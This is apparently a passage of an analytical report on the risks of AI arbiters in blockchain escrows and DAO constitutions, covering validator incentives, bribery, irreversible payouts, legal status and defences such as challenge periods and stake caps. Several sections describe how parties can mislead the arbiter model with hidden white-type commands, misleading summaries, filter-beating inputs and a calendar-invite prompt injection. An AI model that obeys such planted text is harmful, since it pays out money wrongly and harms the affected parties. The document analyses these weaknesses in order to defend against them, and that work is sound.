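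The tools supplied with the software are simpler. According to GenLayer's *Greyboxing Documentation*, the built-in text filters remove invisible characters and standardise spacing and the encoding of letters. The image filters alter sharpness, add random noise and recompress the picture. These filters should stop some crude injections and some images that depend on exact pixel values. White type on a white page would still get through, because its letters are ordinary. So would the developer's claim that the failed cards were "unsupported".

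The documentation makes each validator responsible for its own protection because attackers can study any preset that comes with the software. This reasoning is sound, but the defence only works if validators set up different protections, and they may not bother. The setup guide calls greyboxing an advanced feature that requires some programming. GenLayer also promotes it as a way for validators to cut their costs, which could mean shorter prompts and cheaper models.

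Stronger filters can also damage honest evidence. A paraphrase may turn "within five days of delivery" into "shortly after delivery", and recompression may blur the error message in a client's screenshot. If five validators each receive a different paraphrase, they are in effect ruling on slightly different agreements.

GenLayer gives no success rates for attacks with and without greyboxing. The closest independent evidence is Nasr and colleagues' study of other systems, in which adaptive attacks beat most filters more than 90% of the time. They attacked one filter at a time, so a text that has to pass several unknown filters should be harder to find. The added difficulty depends on how much the validators' settings actually differ.

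### What the network pays validators for

Validators earn a fee if they vote with the majority and lose money if they vote against a clear one. The network has no other way to tell a right vote from a wrong one. *Optimistic Democracy* puts the usual cost of a transaction below a dollar, so each of five validators earns perhaps 10 cents. Suppose the penalty for being in the minority is also 10 cents. With plausible figures for the cost of a model, a validator has three options:

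| What the validator does | Cost per vote | Chance of being in the majority | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a strong model | 6 cents | 97% | 3.4 cents |
| Runs a small model | 0.2 cents | 90% | 7.8 cents |
| Votes "agree" without running a model | 0 cents | 95% | 9.0 cents |

Encrypted votes stop validators from copying one another, but a lazy validator can still vote to agree with the leader without checking, assuming the leader is usually right. This may go undetected while attacks are rare, because most of those votes will be correct.

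This laziness removes much of the jury's protection. Suppose an attack has fooled the leader and has a 20% chance of fooling each of the other four jurors' models. If all four jurors run their models, the false proposal gets the two more votes it needs for a majority 18% of the time. If each juror has a 50% chance of agreeing without running its model, the proposal passes 82% of the time.

Small models can do nearly as much damage. Subramanian's prepared note fooled Claude Opus 5.5 0.4% of the time and the small open model Qwen3.5-4B 77.3% of the time. At those rates, a jury with two copies of Opus and three of the small model would be fooled between 46% and 77% of the time, depending on how often the three small models failed on the same cases.

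A conscientious validator may expect to lose money by voting honestly. Suppose his model finds the exception in the annex that entitles the client to a refund, but he expects most models to overlook it. If he thinks there is a 70% chance that the majority will vote "release", voting the same way earns him 4 cents on average, and an honest vote for a refund costs him 4. Greyboxing lets him rewrite the prompt, so he could even use his model to predict how other models will vote.

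If an appeal overturns a ruling, the validators who supported it lose money, which gives them some reason to take care. But this penalty deters them only if someone appeals and wins. GenLayer treats the matter as unsettled, since its roadmap lists the treatment of honest, lazy and malicious validators among the questions for the Bradbury network. The company says it has simulated malicious participants and is writing a formal specification. Its published fee simulator checks that payments follow the rules for a given set of votes, so it cannot show whether the votes were right.

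### The P + epsilon bribe

A developer could also pay the validators directly. As a16z crypto argues, nobody can bribe a model, but somebody operates each model and decides what vote to send. Buterin's *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) describes a particularly cheap way to bribe voters in any system that rewards them for voting with the majority. The briber promises to pay anyone who votes for the false answer the normal reward (*P*) plus a small extra sum (epsilon), but only if that answer loses.

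On GenLayer the promise would also have to cover the penalty for voting with the minority. With a fee of 10 cents, a penalty of 10 and an extra cent, the developer offers 21 cents to each validator who votes "release" and ends up on the losing side. A validator on a panel of five would compare these results:

| How the other four vote | He votes "refund" | He votes "release" |
|---|---|---|
| Three or four for "refund" | Gains 10 cents | Gains 11 cents (21 from the developer, less the 10-cent penalty) |
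| Two each way | Gains 10 cents | Gains 10 cents |
| Three or four for "release" | Loses 10 cents | Gains 10 cents |

Voting "release" is never worse for a validator and usually better, whatever he expects the others to do. If all five validators reason this way, they all vote "release", the network pays their normal fees and the developer owes nothing. At most two validators can vote "release" and still lose, so the developer needs only 42 cents in reserve to back the promise. With a jury of 1,000, he would need about 105 dollars.

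Random selection does not prevent this, because the developer can make the offer to anyone the network selects. The votes become public once the validators reveal them, so a smart contract could check them and pay automatically, and the validators would not have to trust him. One practical obstacle is that validators run automated software and vote within minutes, so they would have to set it up in advance to look for bribes. Another is that a public offer would warn the client. No such bribe on GenLayer has come to light, and there has been little to gain from one, since the token was not yet on sale in July.

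The validators' stakes could make the bribe much more expensive, but GenLayer's rules are unclear on whether validators lose stake for supporting a fraud. The page on penalties lists only missed deadlines as grounds for losing part of a stake, while the page on staking also lists supporting fraudulent transactions. Suppose a validator's stake of 42,000 GEN is worth 4,200 dollars, and a validator who supports a fraud has a 10% chance of losing all of it. He would want at least 420 dollars for his vote, whether or not the bribe succeeded. Three votes would cost 1,260 dollars, far less than a 100,000-dollar escrow. But if the client could keep appealing up to a jury of 1,000, the developer would need 501 votes, which would cost about 210,000 dollars, more than twice the escrow.

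For that threat to work, the network has to decide which votes were fraudulent. A validator who took the bribe and one whose model misread the annex both voted "release", so a rule harsh enough to deter bribery would also take 4,200 dollars from the validator whose model made a mistake, over a fee of 10 cents.

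## What a false ruling does under a contract and under a constitution

A contract pays out on a false verdict whether one model issued it or a thousand validators voted for it. How much of the money anyone can recover depends on how fast it moves and who has the power to reverse a payment. If the AI was applying a constitution, the false ruling may also affect who controls the remaining money.

### Where the escrow money goes

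If the arbiter approves the website with the broken checkout, the contract transfers 100,000 USDC to the developer's address. On Ethereum, the transfer enters a block within seconds and normally reaches finality in about 15 minutes, after which the blockchain will not reverse it. Validators who tried to replace a finalised block would forfeit at least a third of all the ether that secures the network.

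This finality applies only to the ledger. A court can still order the developer to repay the money, even after an arbitration network's appeal period has ended, but only if it can find him.

Within an hour, the developer can exchange the USDC for ether in an automated trading contract, send the ether across a bridge to another blockchain and divide it among new addresses. Other traders soon withdraw the client's USDC from the trading contract in their own exchanges. Reversing the payment would then mean taking money from people who had nothing to do with the website.

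Circle can freeze USDC at a particular address, but nobody can freeze ether that way. A client who notices the fault the next morning, after the exchange into ether, may therefore be too late to have the money frozen. Circle also cannot judge whether a checkout works, so it would probably wait for a court order before freezing any USDC.

Suing is slow and uncertain. Suppose a client loses 100,000 dollars and hires an investigator, who charges 5,000 dollars and has a 50% chance of identifying the developer. If the investigator succeeds, the client can file a lawsuit that costs 20,000 dollars and has an 80% chance of winning him a 100,000-dollar award, of which he expects to collect half. His expected recovery is 20,000 dollars and his expected costs are 15,000, so on average he gains 5,000 dollars by trying. A client who lost 500 dollars would spend far more than he could recover.

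Victims can sometimes recover money by negotiating. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about 110 million dollars from Mango Markets, a trading platform run by smart contracts, by exploiting a flaw in its design, as DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* recounts. He returned 67 million in a settlement with the DAO that ran the platform, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. The victims recovered about 60% within weeks, more than most lawsuits would bring. But Eisenberg had publicly acknowledged the trades and had reason to fear prosecution, so he had much more reason to negotiate than an anonymous developer with 100,000 dollars would.

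### Why a better model comes too late

The operator may find the weakness and replace the model *M* with an improved one, *M′*, which returns "does not meet the specification" when given the same specification and evidence. This doesn't help the client, because the contract already applied its rule once, using *M*, and its balance is now zero. The new answer could change the outcome only if the contract's author had written a function for reopening disputes and kept some money back.

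A false ruling puts other contracts that use the same arbiter in more danger. Where evidence is public, anyone can read the submission that worked and adapt it, so preparing another attack costs almost nothing. In the earlier 500-dollar dispute with a 10-dollar bond, an attacker who pays nothing for preparation breaks even at a success rate of 2%.

Parties who fixed the model and prompt in advance are in the worst position, because the operator cannot give them *M′* without breaking the commitment that was supposed to protect them. Both sides of each contract could agree to the change, but a developer who plans to use the attack will refuse.

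The operator could pause every open contract if the code allows it. Suppose 300 escrows are open and hold an average of 2,000 dollars each. If one developer in 20 copies the attack and it works 60% of the time, leaving the contracts open costs clients about 18,000 dollars. A pause prevents that loss but delays payment to the 285 honest developers. If the operator announces the reason for the pause, attackers also learn where to look for the weakness, in this arbiter and in others that run the same model.

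### What it took to reverse The DAO

The best-known reversal on a major blockchain followed an attack on The DAO that involved no AI. The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum whose members used tokens to vote on projects. In 2016 it held about a seventh of all ether.

Its withdrawal function sent ether to a member before reducing that member's balance. On 17 June 2016 an attacker used a contract that responded to each payment by requesting another, so the function kept paying against a balance it had not yet updated. About 3.6 million ether, then worth more than 50 million dollars, moved into a copy of the fund that the attacker controlled. The loss came from code that ran as written but not as its programmers had intended, and no arbiter had misread anything.

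The fund's rules locked the ether in that copy for about four weeks. In that time, Ethereum's developers wrote new software with a one-off exception that moved the ether from The DAO and its copies to a refund contract. Most of the network's operators installed it, and the change took effect on 20 July. This was a hard fork, a change of rules that computers running the old software reject. Some operators refused to install the new software and continued the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether.

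The rescue depended on an unusual delay. If the attacker had been able to sell the ether on the first day, the fork would have had to take it from the buyers or let them keep it. People could also see which coins to move without holding a hearing, and a large share of the network's users had invested in the fund and wanted their money back. Ethereum now supports far more contracts, and after a similar fork today, companies such as Circle would have to decide which of the two ledgers their dollars belonged to.

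Since then, sympathy for the victims has not been enough to get Ethereum's rules changed. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a shared program that many wallets made by the company Parity depended on, freezing more than 500,000 ether. Nobody seriously disputed who owned the ether, but a proposal to change the rules to release it did not win enough support.

Smaller networks can intervene more easily. DL News reported that Gnosis Chain carried out a hard fork to recover $9 million lost in the Balancer theft. A network built for AI arbitration might be small enough to do the same, but its operators would first have to agree that a verdict was false. They can trace stolen coins, but to judge whether work met a clause such as "professional and in keeping with the brand", they would have to decide the dispute again themselves. If a few operators can reverse a false verdict, people who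 lose under sound verdicts will ask for reversals too.

### When the text is a constitution

Buterin's January 2024 essay gives two examples of questions for an AI judge. One is whether work delivered under a contract is acceptable, as in the website escrow. The other is how to interpret a constitution written in ordinary language, such as Optimism's Law of Chains.

Optimism is a blockchain that handles transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and relies on Ethereum for security. Its software also underlies a group of blockchains called the Superchain. The Law of Chains, published in 2023, sets out what users, the people who govern each chain and the companies that operate it may expect from one another. For example, it promises users that the chains will follow the shared rules and stay available.

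Suppose an operator holds back a gambling site's transactions for six hours and says it was managing congestion. Someone has to decide whether this broke the promise. A ruling that it did not would allow every other operator in the group to do the same, and users of those chains would lose protection because of a dispute they may never have heard of. People currently settle such questions through Optimism's governance process, so Buterin's example describes only a possible use of AI.

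Cardano, another blockchain, shows how a constitution can control money directly. Talmon and Elem (2026), in *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*, describe a treasury of about 1.47 billion ADA, the network's token, worth some 235 million dollars in July 2026. Two groups must approve a withdrawal:

- Elected representatives vote with the tokens that holders have delegated to them, and 67% of the participating stake must be in favour.
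- A constitutional committee votes on whether the payment complies with the constitution. Each member has one vote, and on the interim committee of seven, five had to agree.

If both approve, the ledger pays at the start of the next five-day period without anyone's signature. The committee consists of people and organisations. An AI that replaced it would be a constitutional arbiter in the full sense, because the ledger would act on its answer.

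Such an arbiter could not release money by itself, since the representatives would still have to approve. Their approval is less protection than it seems, because only about 16% of the circulating ADA was delegated for governance in March 2026, and Talmon and Elem's figures imply that the 25 largest representatives could together reach 67% of the voting power. Buying that much would cost about 620 million dollars, far more than the treasury holds, but representatives vote mostly with other people's tokens, so an attacker would instead need to persuade representatives or become one.

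A false ruling of "unconstitutional", by contrast, would take effect on its own. An attacker who misled the AI could block a payment no matter how many representatives supported it. He might block payment for a competitor's project, or for an urgent repair to a flaw he was exploiting.

### What a constitutional ruling puts at risk

A false verdict in the website escrow can cost the client at most 100,000 dollars, all that the contract holds. A treasury has no such natural limit, but Cardano's constitution provides for a cap on withdrawals, set at 350 million ADA for 2025, or about 24% of what the treasury held in July 2026. Talmon and Elem write that the ledger automatically rejects anything above the cap. They also say that representatives set the cap through a type of vote that changes nothing on the ledger, so someone must copy the figure into a script or check it by hand. If the AI did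 the checking, a misreading could also remove the limit.

A false ruling can also affect who controls later rulings. On Cardano, a new constitution needs approval from the committee, the representatives and the block producers. An AI acting as the committee would therefore help decide which constitution it applied in future. Suppose an amendment requires the arbiter to follow "interpretive guidance" from a named software company. If the AI accepts this as a clarification and the voters approve it too, the company can steer every later ruling without manipulating the model again.

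Cardano's designers avoided one version of this problem by giving the committee no vote on its own replacement, so an AI in its place could not keep itself in office by ruling its removal unconstitutional. Removing it would still require a vote of no confidence backed by 67% of the representatives' stake and 51% of the block producers'. Until the voters elected a successor, nobody could make a payment that requires the committee's approval.

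A false ruling can also become precedent. A language model doesn't retain its earlier rulings, but an operator who wants consistent decisions may add them to the prompt, where a false one can affect every later dispute. An attacker can exploit this by bringing a small, sympathetic case first. Members who ignored it because little money was involved will find that it governs a large one. The parties to an escrow at least chose the arbiter and the terms, whereas someone who bought a DAO's token last week never accepted the earlier dispute or its result.

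### A treasury proposal with a misleading justification

A DAO might have 50 million dollars and an AI arbiter that must approve each payment before members vote on it. The DAO's constitution says that treasury funds may go only to work that benefits the protocol as a whole. No payment may exceed 5% of the treasury.

A company asks for 2.5 million dollars to build a wallet. In its 40-page justification, it truthfully writes that "every member of the community will be able to download the wallet without charge". But under an annex, the company will own the code and may charge for each transaction after the first year. The money would therefore pay for a private product with a free trial, and the constitution does not allow such spending.

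As on Cardano, the full text stays outside the ledger, and the proposal contains a link and a hash. The hash proves that members and the AI have read the same document, but not that the summary on page 1 fairly describes the annex on page 38. The AI accepts the summary and rules that a free wallet benefits everyone. Members approve the payment, and the contract sends it.

Whether the AI arbiter makes the DAO safer depends on what members do after seeing its ruling. Suppose members would pass 20% of misleading proposals without the arbiter, and the arbiter approves 30% of misleading proposals.

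| How members vote | Misleading proposals that succeed |
|---|---|
| No AI; members read each proposal | 20% |
| AI rules first; members read just as carefully | 6% |
| AI rules first; members pass 90% of what it approves | 27% |

The last row is plausible because members can read a ruling of "constitutional" in a second instead of spending an hour on 40 pages. An arbiter that catches most misleading proposals can still leave the treasury worse protected if members stop checking proposals themselves.

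The 5% limit slows the loss but does not stop it. If the company's friends submit similar proposals and each payment takes 5% of what remains, 14 payments remove just over half of the treasury. Later proposals can also cite the first ruling as precedent that a free download is enough.

A deposit would deter the company only if the company could lose it. Cardano requires a deposit of 100,000 ADA, about 16,000 dollars in July 2026, but returns it whether the proposal passes or expires. The deposit discourages people from flooding the system with proposals, but someone with one carefully prepared deception risks little more than losing the use of the money for a few weeks.

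### Buterin's warning of September 2025

Twenty months after his essay, Buterin gave a much blunter opinion on AI that allocates funds. *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance,’ Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative* (Richardson, 2025) reports that he was responding to a demonstration by Eito Miyamura, co-founder of EdisonWatch. Miyamura had sent a calendar invitation containing hidden commands that could make ChatGPT reveal the private data of a user who had connected it to other applications. The attacker needed only the victim's email address.

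Buterin concluded that "naive 'AI governance'" was a bad idea. If an AI distributes money to contributors, he wrote, people will insert "a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they can. A jailbreak is text that makes a model ignore its restrictions. The demonstration involved an assistant with access to someone's email, not a treasury, so it is evidence that hidden commands can work but little evidence of how often an arbiter would obey one. His point about motive is stronger, because a fund that invites applications from the public receives text from everyone who wants its money.

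He proposed "info finance", in which anyone can contribute a model, anyone can check the results, and a human jury evaluates them, instead of the organisers building one model into the system. He expected this to be more robust because the models would differ, and because the people who contributed them and outside speculators would profit from spotting errors quickly. The evidence that models often fail together weakens his first reason. The second depends on the rewards. A speculator will look for a misleading annex if finding it pays more than an hour's work, and if the money has not already gone.

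The closest trial of this idea is Deep Funding, a project Buterin has supported since late 2024. Under its design, contestants submit models that estimate how much each open-source project has contributed to Ethereum. Human jurors compare a sample of projects, and the models that agree best with the jurors are meant to determine how to divide a fixed, donated sum. The models do not interpret a constitution. No trial in 2025 or 2026 is known to have given an AI binding power over a DAO's constitution or its whole treasury.

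### Whether the ruling is an arbitral award

Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 jurisdictions can recognise and enforce an arbitral award. A court can also annul an award, for instance if the tribunal lacked jurisdiction or the award conflicts with public policy.

Kleros maintains that its jury decisions fit within a legally binding arbitration process. Hochgürtel, in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, written with the Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmueller, rejects this for both Kleros and UMA. The argument runs as follows:

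1. Arbitrators must look for the answer that the facts and the applicable rules best justify.
2. Kleros and UMA reward participants for predicting how the majority will vote.
3. A correct prediction may coincide with the right answer, but making it is a different activity from judging.
4. The result is therefore not an award, even when it is correct.

Kleros replies that voters will expect others to choose the honest answer. Hochgürtel and Eidenmueller object that people seldom bring a dispute when the right answer is obvious, and that voters can just as easily converge on a shared prejudice. They add that tribunal members exchange arguments, while Kleros prevents jurors from seeing one another's votes.

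Their argument concerns human voters, but it applies fairly directly to GenLayer's validators, who also earn their fees by siding with the majority. It has less force against a single AI arbiter, which is not rewarded for predicting a vote and can give reasons for its ruling. Other obstacles remain, such as French law on domestic arbitration, which allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator.

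The developer may not care whether the ruling counts as an award, because he already has the money. An award could be a disadvantage for the client, because courts rarely reconsider the merits, such as whether the checkout worked. If the ruling is not an award, the client can sue for breach of the specification, unless the agreement makes the AI's answer conclusive. English courts generally enforce agreements to accept an expert's decision, except in cases of fraud or where the expert departs from his instructions.

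Manipulation can invalidate an award too. The US Federal Arbitration Act lets a court vacate an award obtained by "corruption, fraud, or undue means". The losing party has three months to apply, which may be too short if the attack is discovered only when the operator publishes its old model a year later. Vacating the award would change the parties' legal rights but not the ledger, so the client would still have to collect the 100,000 dollars the developer owed.

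A ruling under a constitution fits arbitration less well than one under a contract, because arbitration rests on the parties' consent. Two firms can sign a clause naming an AI as arbitrator, but it is much more doubtful that someone agrees to arbitrate merely by buying a token, when the constitution is a linked document they may never have opened.

### What the Mango Markets case does and does not settle

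Eisenberg traded with himself to raise the price of MNGO, Mango Markets' token, then used his inflated position as collateral to borrow $110 million in other assets. In April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that prosecutors could still retry him on the vacated charges.

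The wire fraud acquittal is the part of the case relevant to AI arbiters. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the victim's decision. Prosecutors said that Eisenberg made one by pressing a button marked "borrow" when he did not intend to repay. The judge found no evidence that Mango Markets had asked him to promise repayment. The platform had no terms of service, and the button could just as well have been labeled "access collateral". The software, rather than Eisenberg, had also measured the value of his collateral, so he had not misstated it.

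In their appeal, filed on 22 December 2025, prosecutors argue that "borrow" plainly implies repayment and that the platform's user guide described borrowers' obligations. They compare the software to programs banks use to approve loans, because people controlled it and could pause it. No decision on the appeal is known, and another judge has since followed the acquittal.

That judge, Jessica Clarke, acquitted the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno on 16 November 2026, a year after a jury failed to reach a verdict. They had taken about 25 million dollars from automated trading programs on Ethereum. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that they lured the programs into making trades, used a software flaw to see those trades early, and substituted transactions that made the programs lose money. Clarke relied on the Eisenberg ruling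 and held that traders' expectations about how a system works are not promises by the people who use it, and that frustrating the "spirit" of a system is not fraud in itself.

Part of the case concerned false data. The brothers had signed a block header with two important fields set to zero. The relay, the service that passed blocks between participants, never checked those fields, so the zeros did not affect its actions, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case*, which summarises CoinDesk's report. An AI arbiter, by contrast, reads what the developer writes and bases its ruling on it.

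The website escrow also has a written specification in which the developer promised a working checkout. Mango Markets had no such specification, and the judge in that case could treat "borrow" as an arbitrary label because only the code gave it effect. Parties choose an AI arbiter so that ordinary words will have their ordinary meaning, which makes it harder for the developer to argue that his words promised nothing.

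The reasoning in the two acquittals would therefore affect some attacks much more than others. No court has applied any of these cases to an AI arbiter, so the right-hand column is inference.

| What the developer does | Whether there is a false statement |
|---|---|
| Reports that every card works when some fail | Yes |
| Shows the arbiter a working checkout that customers don't get | Probably, since he presents it as the site he delivered |
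| Hides a command to the model in white type | Unclear, because a command is neither true nor false |
| Tests 200 truthful cover notes and submits the one the model approves | Probably not |

Unlike the Brazilian lawyers who hid a command in their petition, the developer owes no professional duties to a court, so a US prosecutor would need to find a false statement or bring a different charge. A DAO member who finds a clause the model misreads and submits a proposal that contains no false statements could make much the same defence as Eisenberg.

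That defence has limits outside the platform. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court in Eisenberg's case judged his trades on other exchanges by their effect on the broader market, regardless of what Mango Markets' code allowed. By the same reasoning, an attacker who rigs a token's price elsewhere to sway an arbiter's ruling could not use the contract's code to excuse the trades.

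Neither acquittal decides whether the victims can recover their money in a civil suit, where the standard of proof is lower and a claim need not depend on fraud. Protos' *Code is Law* notes that Clarke did not decide whether the brothers' conduct was moral or broke laws they were not charged under. In the website escrow, the client could sue for breach of contract without proving that anyone made a false statement. He would have to show that the agreement required a working checkout, that the developer did not deliver one, and that the AI's approval did not settle the question.

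## Human appeals, delays and limits on stakes

A contract receives the same answer, "release", whether the checkout works or the developer has misled the model. A person could find out which by trying to buy something on the site. But anyone with the power to overrule the arbiter could also use that power to help a friend.

### Fixed rules and human discretion

In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) describes this choice for systems that settle questions by vote. He calls a mechanism objective if its participants need only its rules and the data published on it, and subjective if they also need outside information, such as a voter's reputation or knowledge of the event itself. A mechanism is exploitable if its rules make some attack profitable.

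If the true answer is B and 20% of voters dishonestly report A, the votes are the same as if the true answer were A and 80% of voters had taken bribes to report B. No rule that depends only on the votes can tell these cases apart, but people who know the facts can.

Buterin therefore proposed using votes for ordinary questions and letting anyone "raise the alarm" about a wrong answer:

1. After a vote, the voters' deposits stay frozen for an hour.
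2. Someone who thinks the answer is wrong bets a large sum, say 50 times the normal reward.
3. The system splits into two copies, one for each answer, and each copy has its own currency.
4. On the copy that rejects the vote, he gets back twice his bet, at the expense of the voters who were wrong. On the other, he loses it.
5. Users decide which copy to trust.

If users quickly abandon the wrong copy, voting honestly is the only stable strategy. Buterin admits that this is a generous assumption.

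An escrow cannot split in this way because the voting system can copy its own currency, but not the client's 100,000 USDC. Buterin recognized this limit, and his method requires that the mechanism control nothing of value belonging to another system. A fork of the whole blockchain could reverse a ruling, but such forks are too rare to rely on. An escrow therefore needs a person or jury to make the final decision, and the parties have to trust the discretion of whoever decides.

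An AI arbiter can interpret vague language, but the contract still executes its output automatically. An attacker who finds a weakness can keep using it until someone with authority intervenes.

### A limit on the stakes

An operator can leave the arbiter as it is and keep the prize too small to be worth an attack. For an attack that the developer prepares once and uses on *n* contracts, the expected gain is:

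*G* = *n*[*pV* − (1 − *p*)*B*] − *C*

This is negative, so the attack does not pay, when:

*V* < (*C*/*n* + (1 − *p*)*B*) / *p*

With the earlier figures of 5,000 dollars for preparation and a 30% success rate, the cap is about 21,300 dollars for a single use with a 2,000-dollar bond, and 190 dollars for 100 uses with a 10-dollar bond. The table shows how quickly the cap falls if the assumptions are wrong.

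| Uses | Bond | Preparation cost | Success rate | Cap on *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 30% | 21,300 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 500 | 30% | 6,300 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 90% | 5,800 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 500 | 90% | 780 |
| 100 | 10 | 5,000 | 30% | 190 |
| 100 | 10 | 500 | 30% | 40 |

The operator sets the bond but has to guess the other values. If he tries 50 attacks on his arbiter and none works, he can be 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than about 6% of the time. That gives a cap of roughly 115,000 dollars, so the website escrow appears safe. But his tests measured his own skill as an attacker, and a more skilled attacker who succeeds 30% of the time can expect to gain 23,600 dollars from the escrow.

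The cap can also fall without any change to the arbiter. If a new AI tool cuts the cost of preparing attacks from $5,000 to $500, contracts that were safe when the parties signed them become worth attacking. Side bets have a similar effect because they add to *V* without appearing in the contract's balance.

Dividing the work into stages gives only limited protection against an attack that can be reused. Five payments of 20,000 dollars are each below the cap of 21,300, but if the developer can use the same attack on all five, then *n* = 5 and the cap falls to 8,000. Stages do give the client a chance to notice a bad delivery and stop after the first.

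Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, sets a comparable ceiling for a system of human juries on the Solana blockchain. Applications should submit only disputes worth less than the minimum cost of capturing the jury. This cost is easier to estimate than *C* because the jurors' stakes are visible on the ledger.

### Time to object

A challenge period holds the money for a fixed time after the ruling so that the losing party can object. It works best against deceptions that the client can easily discover, such as a server that shows a working checkout only to the arbiter.

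The attack on the 100,000-dollar escrow breaks even at a success rate of about 6.9%. If 30% of attempts mislead the arbiter, the client must therefore get about 77% of the false verdicts reversed to make the attack unprofitable. He will struggle to do so if the time to object runs out while he is asleep. GenLayer's 30 minutes is short for a person, while Schuh sets a default of 72 hours. The objection also has to reach someone who will judge the case differently, since a larger panel of AI models may repeat the first panel's mistake.

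A challenge period lets a dishonest client delay payment by objecting to a good site. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a month's delay on 100,000 dollars costs only about 820 dollars, but a developer who has to pay wages on Friday might accept 90,000 to end the dispute. The contract could require the client to post a bond that compensates the developer if the objection fails. But a bond large enough to discourage stalling may also discourage an honest client with a 500-dollar claim.

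A payment delay applies even if neither party objects. It gives the operator time to notice that the same material has won several disputes, and so reduces the number of times an attacker can use it. In the 500-dollar example, cutting the uses from 100 to five raises the cap from 190 dollars to about 3,360. The delay works only if the operator can stop pending payments, but that power also lets the operator hold an honest developer's money without good reason. The contract could limit this power by ending every hold after a week unless a jury extends it.

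### Split and uncertain verdicts

If three models disagree, the contract still has to send the money somewhere. Suppose a ruling requires all three to agree, and a dishonest party has an independent 30% chance of misleading each one. Preparing the attack costs him $5,000, and he loses a $2,000 bond if he gets nothing. In the table, the dishonest developer has delivered a worthless site, while the dishonest client wants a refund for a good one.

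| What happens to the 100,000 dollars after a split | Dishonest developer's expected gain | Dishonest client's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Client gets a refund | −4,200 | 60,000 |
| Developer gets paid | 60,000 | −4,200 |
| Each gets half | 28,500 | 28,500 |

Ruling for the client whenever the three models disagree stops the developer's attack, because he now has to mislead all three. But the client then has to mislead only one. Dividing the money makes both attacks profitable, even though it looks fair. If people decide these cases instead, a party who misleads one model gets only a hearing.

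A party can also try to force a default by breaking the procedure. Under version 0.0.2 of the manifest draft in *RFC*, a model's answer counts as unresolved if it does not follow the agreed format, and nobody may repeat the run. This rule is meant to stop a party from causing formatting errors to get another chance at a favourable answer. However, a client who benefits from the default could submit evidence designed to make the model answer in the wrong format.

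Missing answers cause a similar problem, since a reported timeout may hide an unfavourable result. The forum participants propose using two signed records, one in which the requester states what he sent and one in which the model's host states what it accepted. The first record alone shows an attempt to submit the case, but not that the host received it. Another participant has built the requester's record into a working review service, though the service still lacks a separately signed receipt from the host.

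The forum's participants also want the record to distinguish "unresolved" from "the client was right", even if both lead to a refund. Otherwise another system that reads the result, such as a reputation service, might count it as a failure by the developer when nobody had established one.

Human juries can also fail to produce a ruling. In Schuh's system, at least two-thirds of a panel must reveal their votes, and the dispute ends without a ruling after three failed panels. The application that holds the money then needs its own default outcome. In Schuh's example, three jurors decide a 2,000-dollar escrow, and each loses 200 dollars for staying silent. A client who expects a refund by default could pay two jurors on each of three panels to say nothing. That would cost him 1,200 dollars in penalties plus the jurors' lost fees, which might still be worthwhile. Schuh regards this as a refund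 and not a wrong ruling, but a developer who did good work still doesn't get paid.

### Refusing disputes the procedure cannot decide

When the parties sign, the manifest draft's software checks the contract for gaps using 15 rules. For example, every measurement must have a named source, and every requirement that an AI will judge must have an agreed prompt. Rejecting a contract at this stage prevents a party from exploiting a missing step later, and it does little harm because nobody has done any work yet.

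A clause such as "professional and in keeping with the brand" would pass if it came with a prompt, even though reasonable people could disagree about the answer. A stricter operator could refuse all such clauses, but the parties wanted an AI arbiter because code could not judge them.

Refusing a case after delivery protects the parties from a confident ruling on a meaningless question, but it is riskier because a party who expects to lose can try to make the case look undecidable. If refusal returns the money to the client, he might submit large amounts of contradictory evidence. Kleros, the human jury service, allows jurors to vote "Refuse to Arbitrate" only where its guidelines or the policy for the case provide for it. Its examples include translation disputes in which the parties have not identified the disputed passages in a long text, and bets on assassinations. Jurors may not withdraw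 just because a case is difficult, since Kleros fears that abstention would make hard cases easier to influence.

### How Kleros escalates a dispute

Kleros has run since 2018 and shows how human appeals work in practice. A dispute over the website would proceed as follows:

1. People who want to serve as jurors stake PNK, Kleros' token, in a court that handles a particular kind of dispute. The system draws jurors at random, with better odds for larger stakes.
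2. The jurors read the evidence, vote and write a short justification.
3. Jurors who voted with the majority earn fees and a share of the money that the others lose.
4. Anyone can appeal. Each appeal roughly doubles the jury, for example from three to seven, then 15 and 31.
5. After enough appeals, the case moves to a Kleros court with a broader remit, and it can eventually reach the General Court.

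The growing juries protect against someone who controls a minority of the tokens. An attacker with 20% of the stake has about a 10% chance of holding a majority on a jury with three seats, 3% with seven seats and 0.4% with 15. An attacker with more than half of the stake would instead benefit from larger juries. Kleros argues that buying that much would be extremely expensive and that the tokens would lose value after an obvious miscarriage of justice. As a last resort, its users could fork the token and exclude the attacker's holdings.

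Appeals quickly become expensive, however. If each juror costs 20 dollars, the first jury costs 60 dollars, and two appeals bring the total to 500 dollars, which would equal the full amount at stake in a 500-dollar dispute.

Kleros lets outsiders pay appeal fees in return for a reward, so a client who can't afford an appeal can still bring one if others believe in the case. In the scheme Kleros describes, backers of the previous round's winner earn a 100% reward if that side wins again, while backers of the loser earn 33% if the result is reversed. An outsider breaks even at a 50% chance of success when backing the previous winner, but needs a 75% chance when backing the previous loser. If an AI arbiter used the same terms for appeals, a false verdict would attract funding more easily than a challenge to it.

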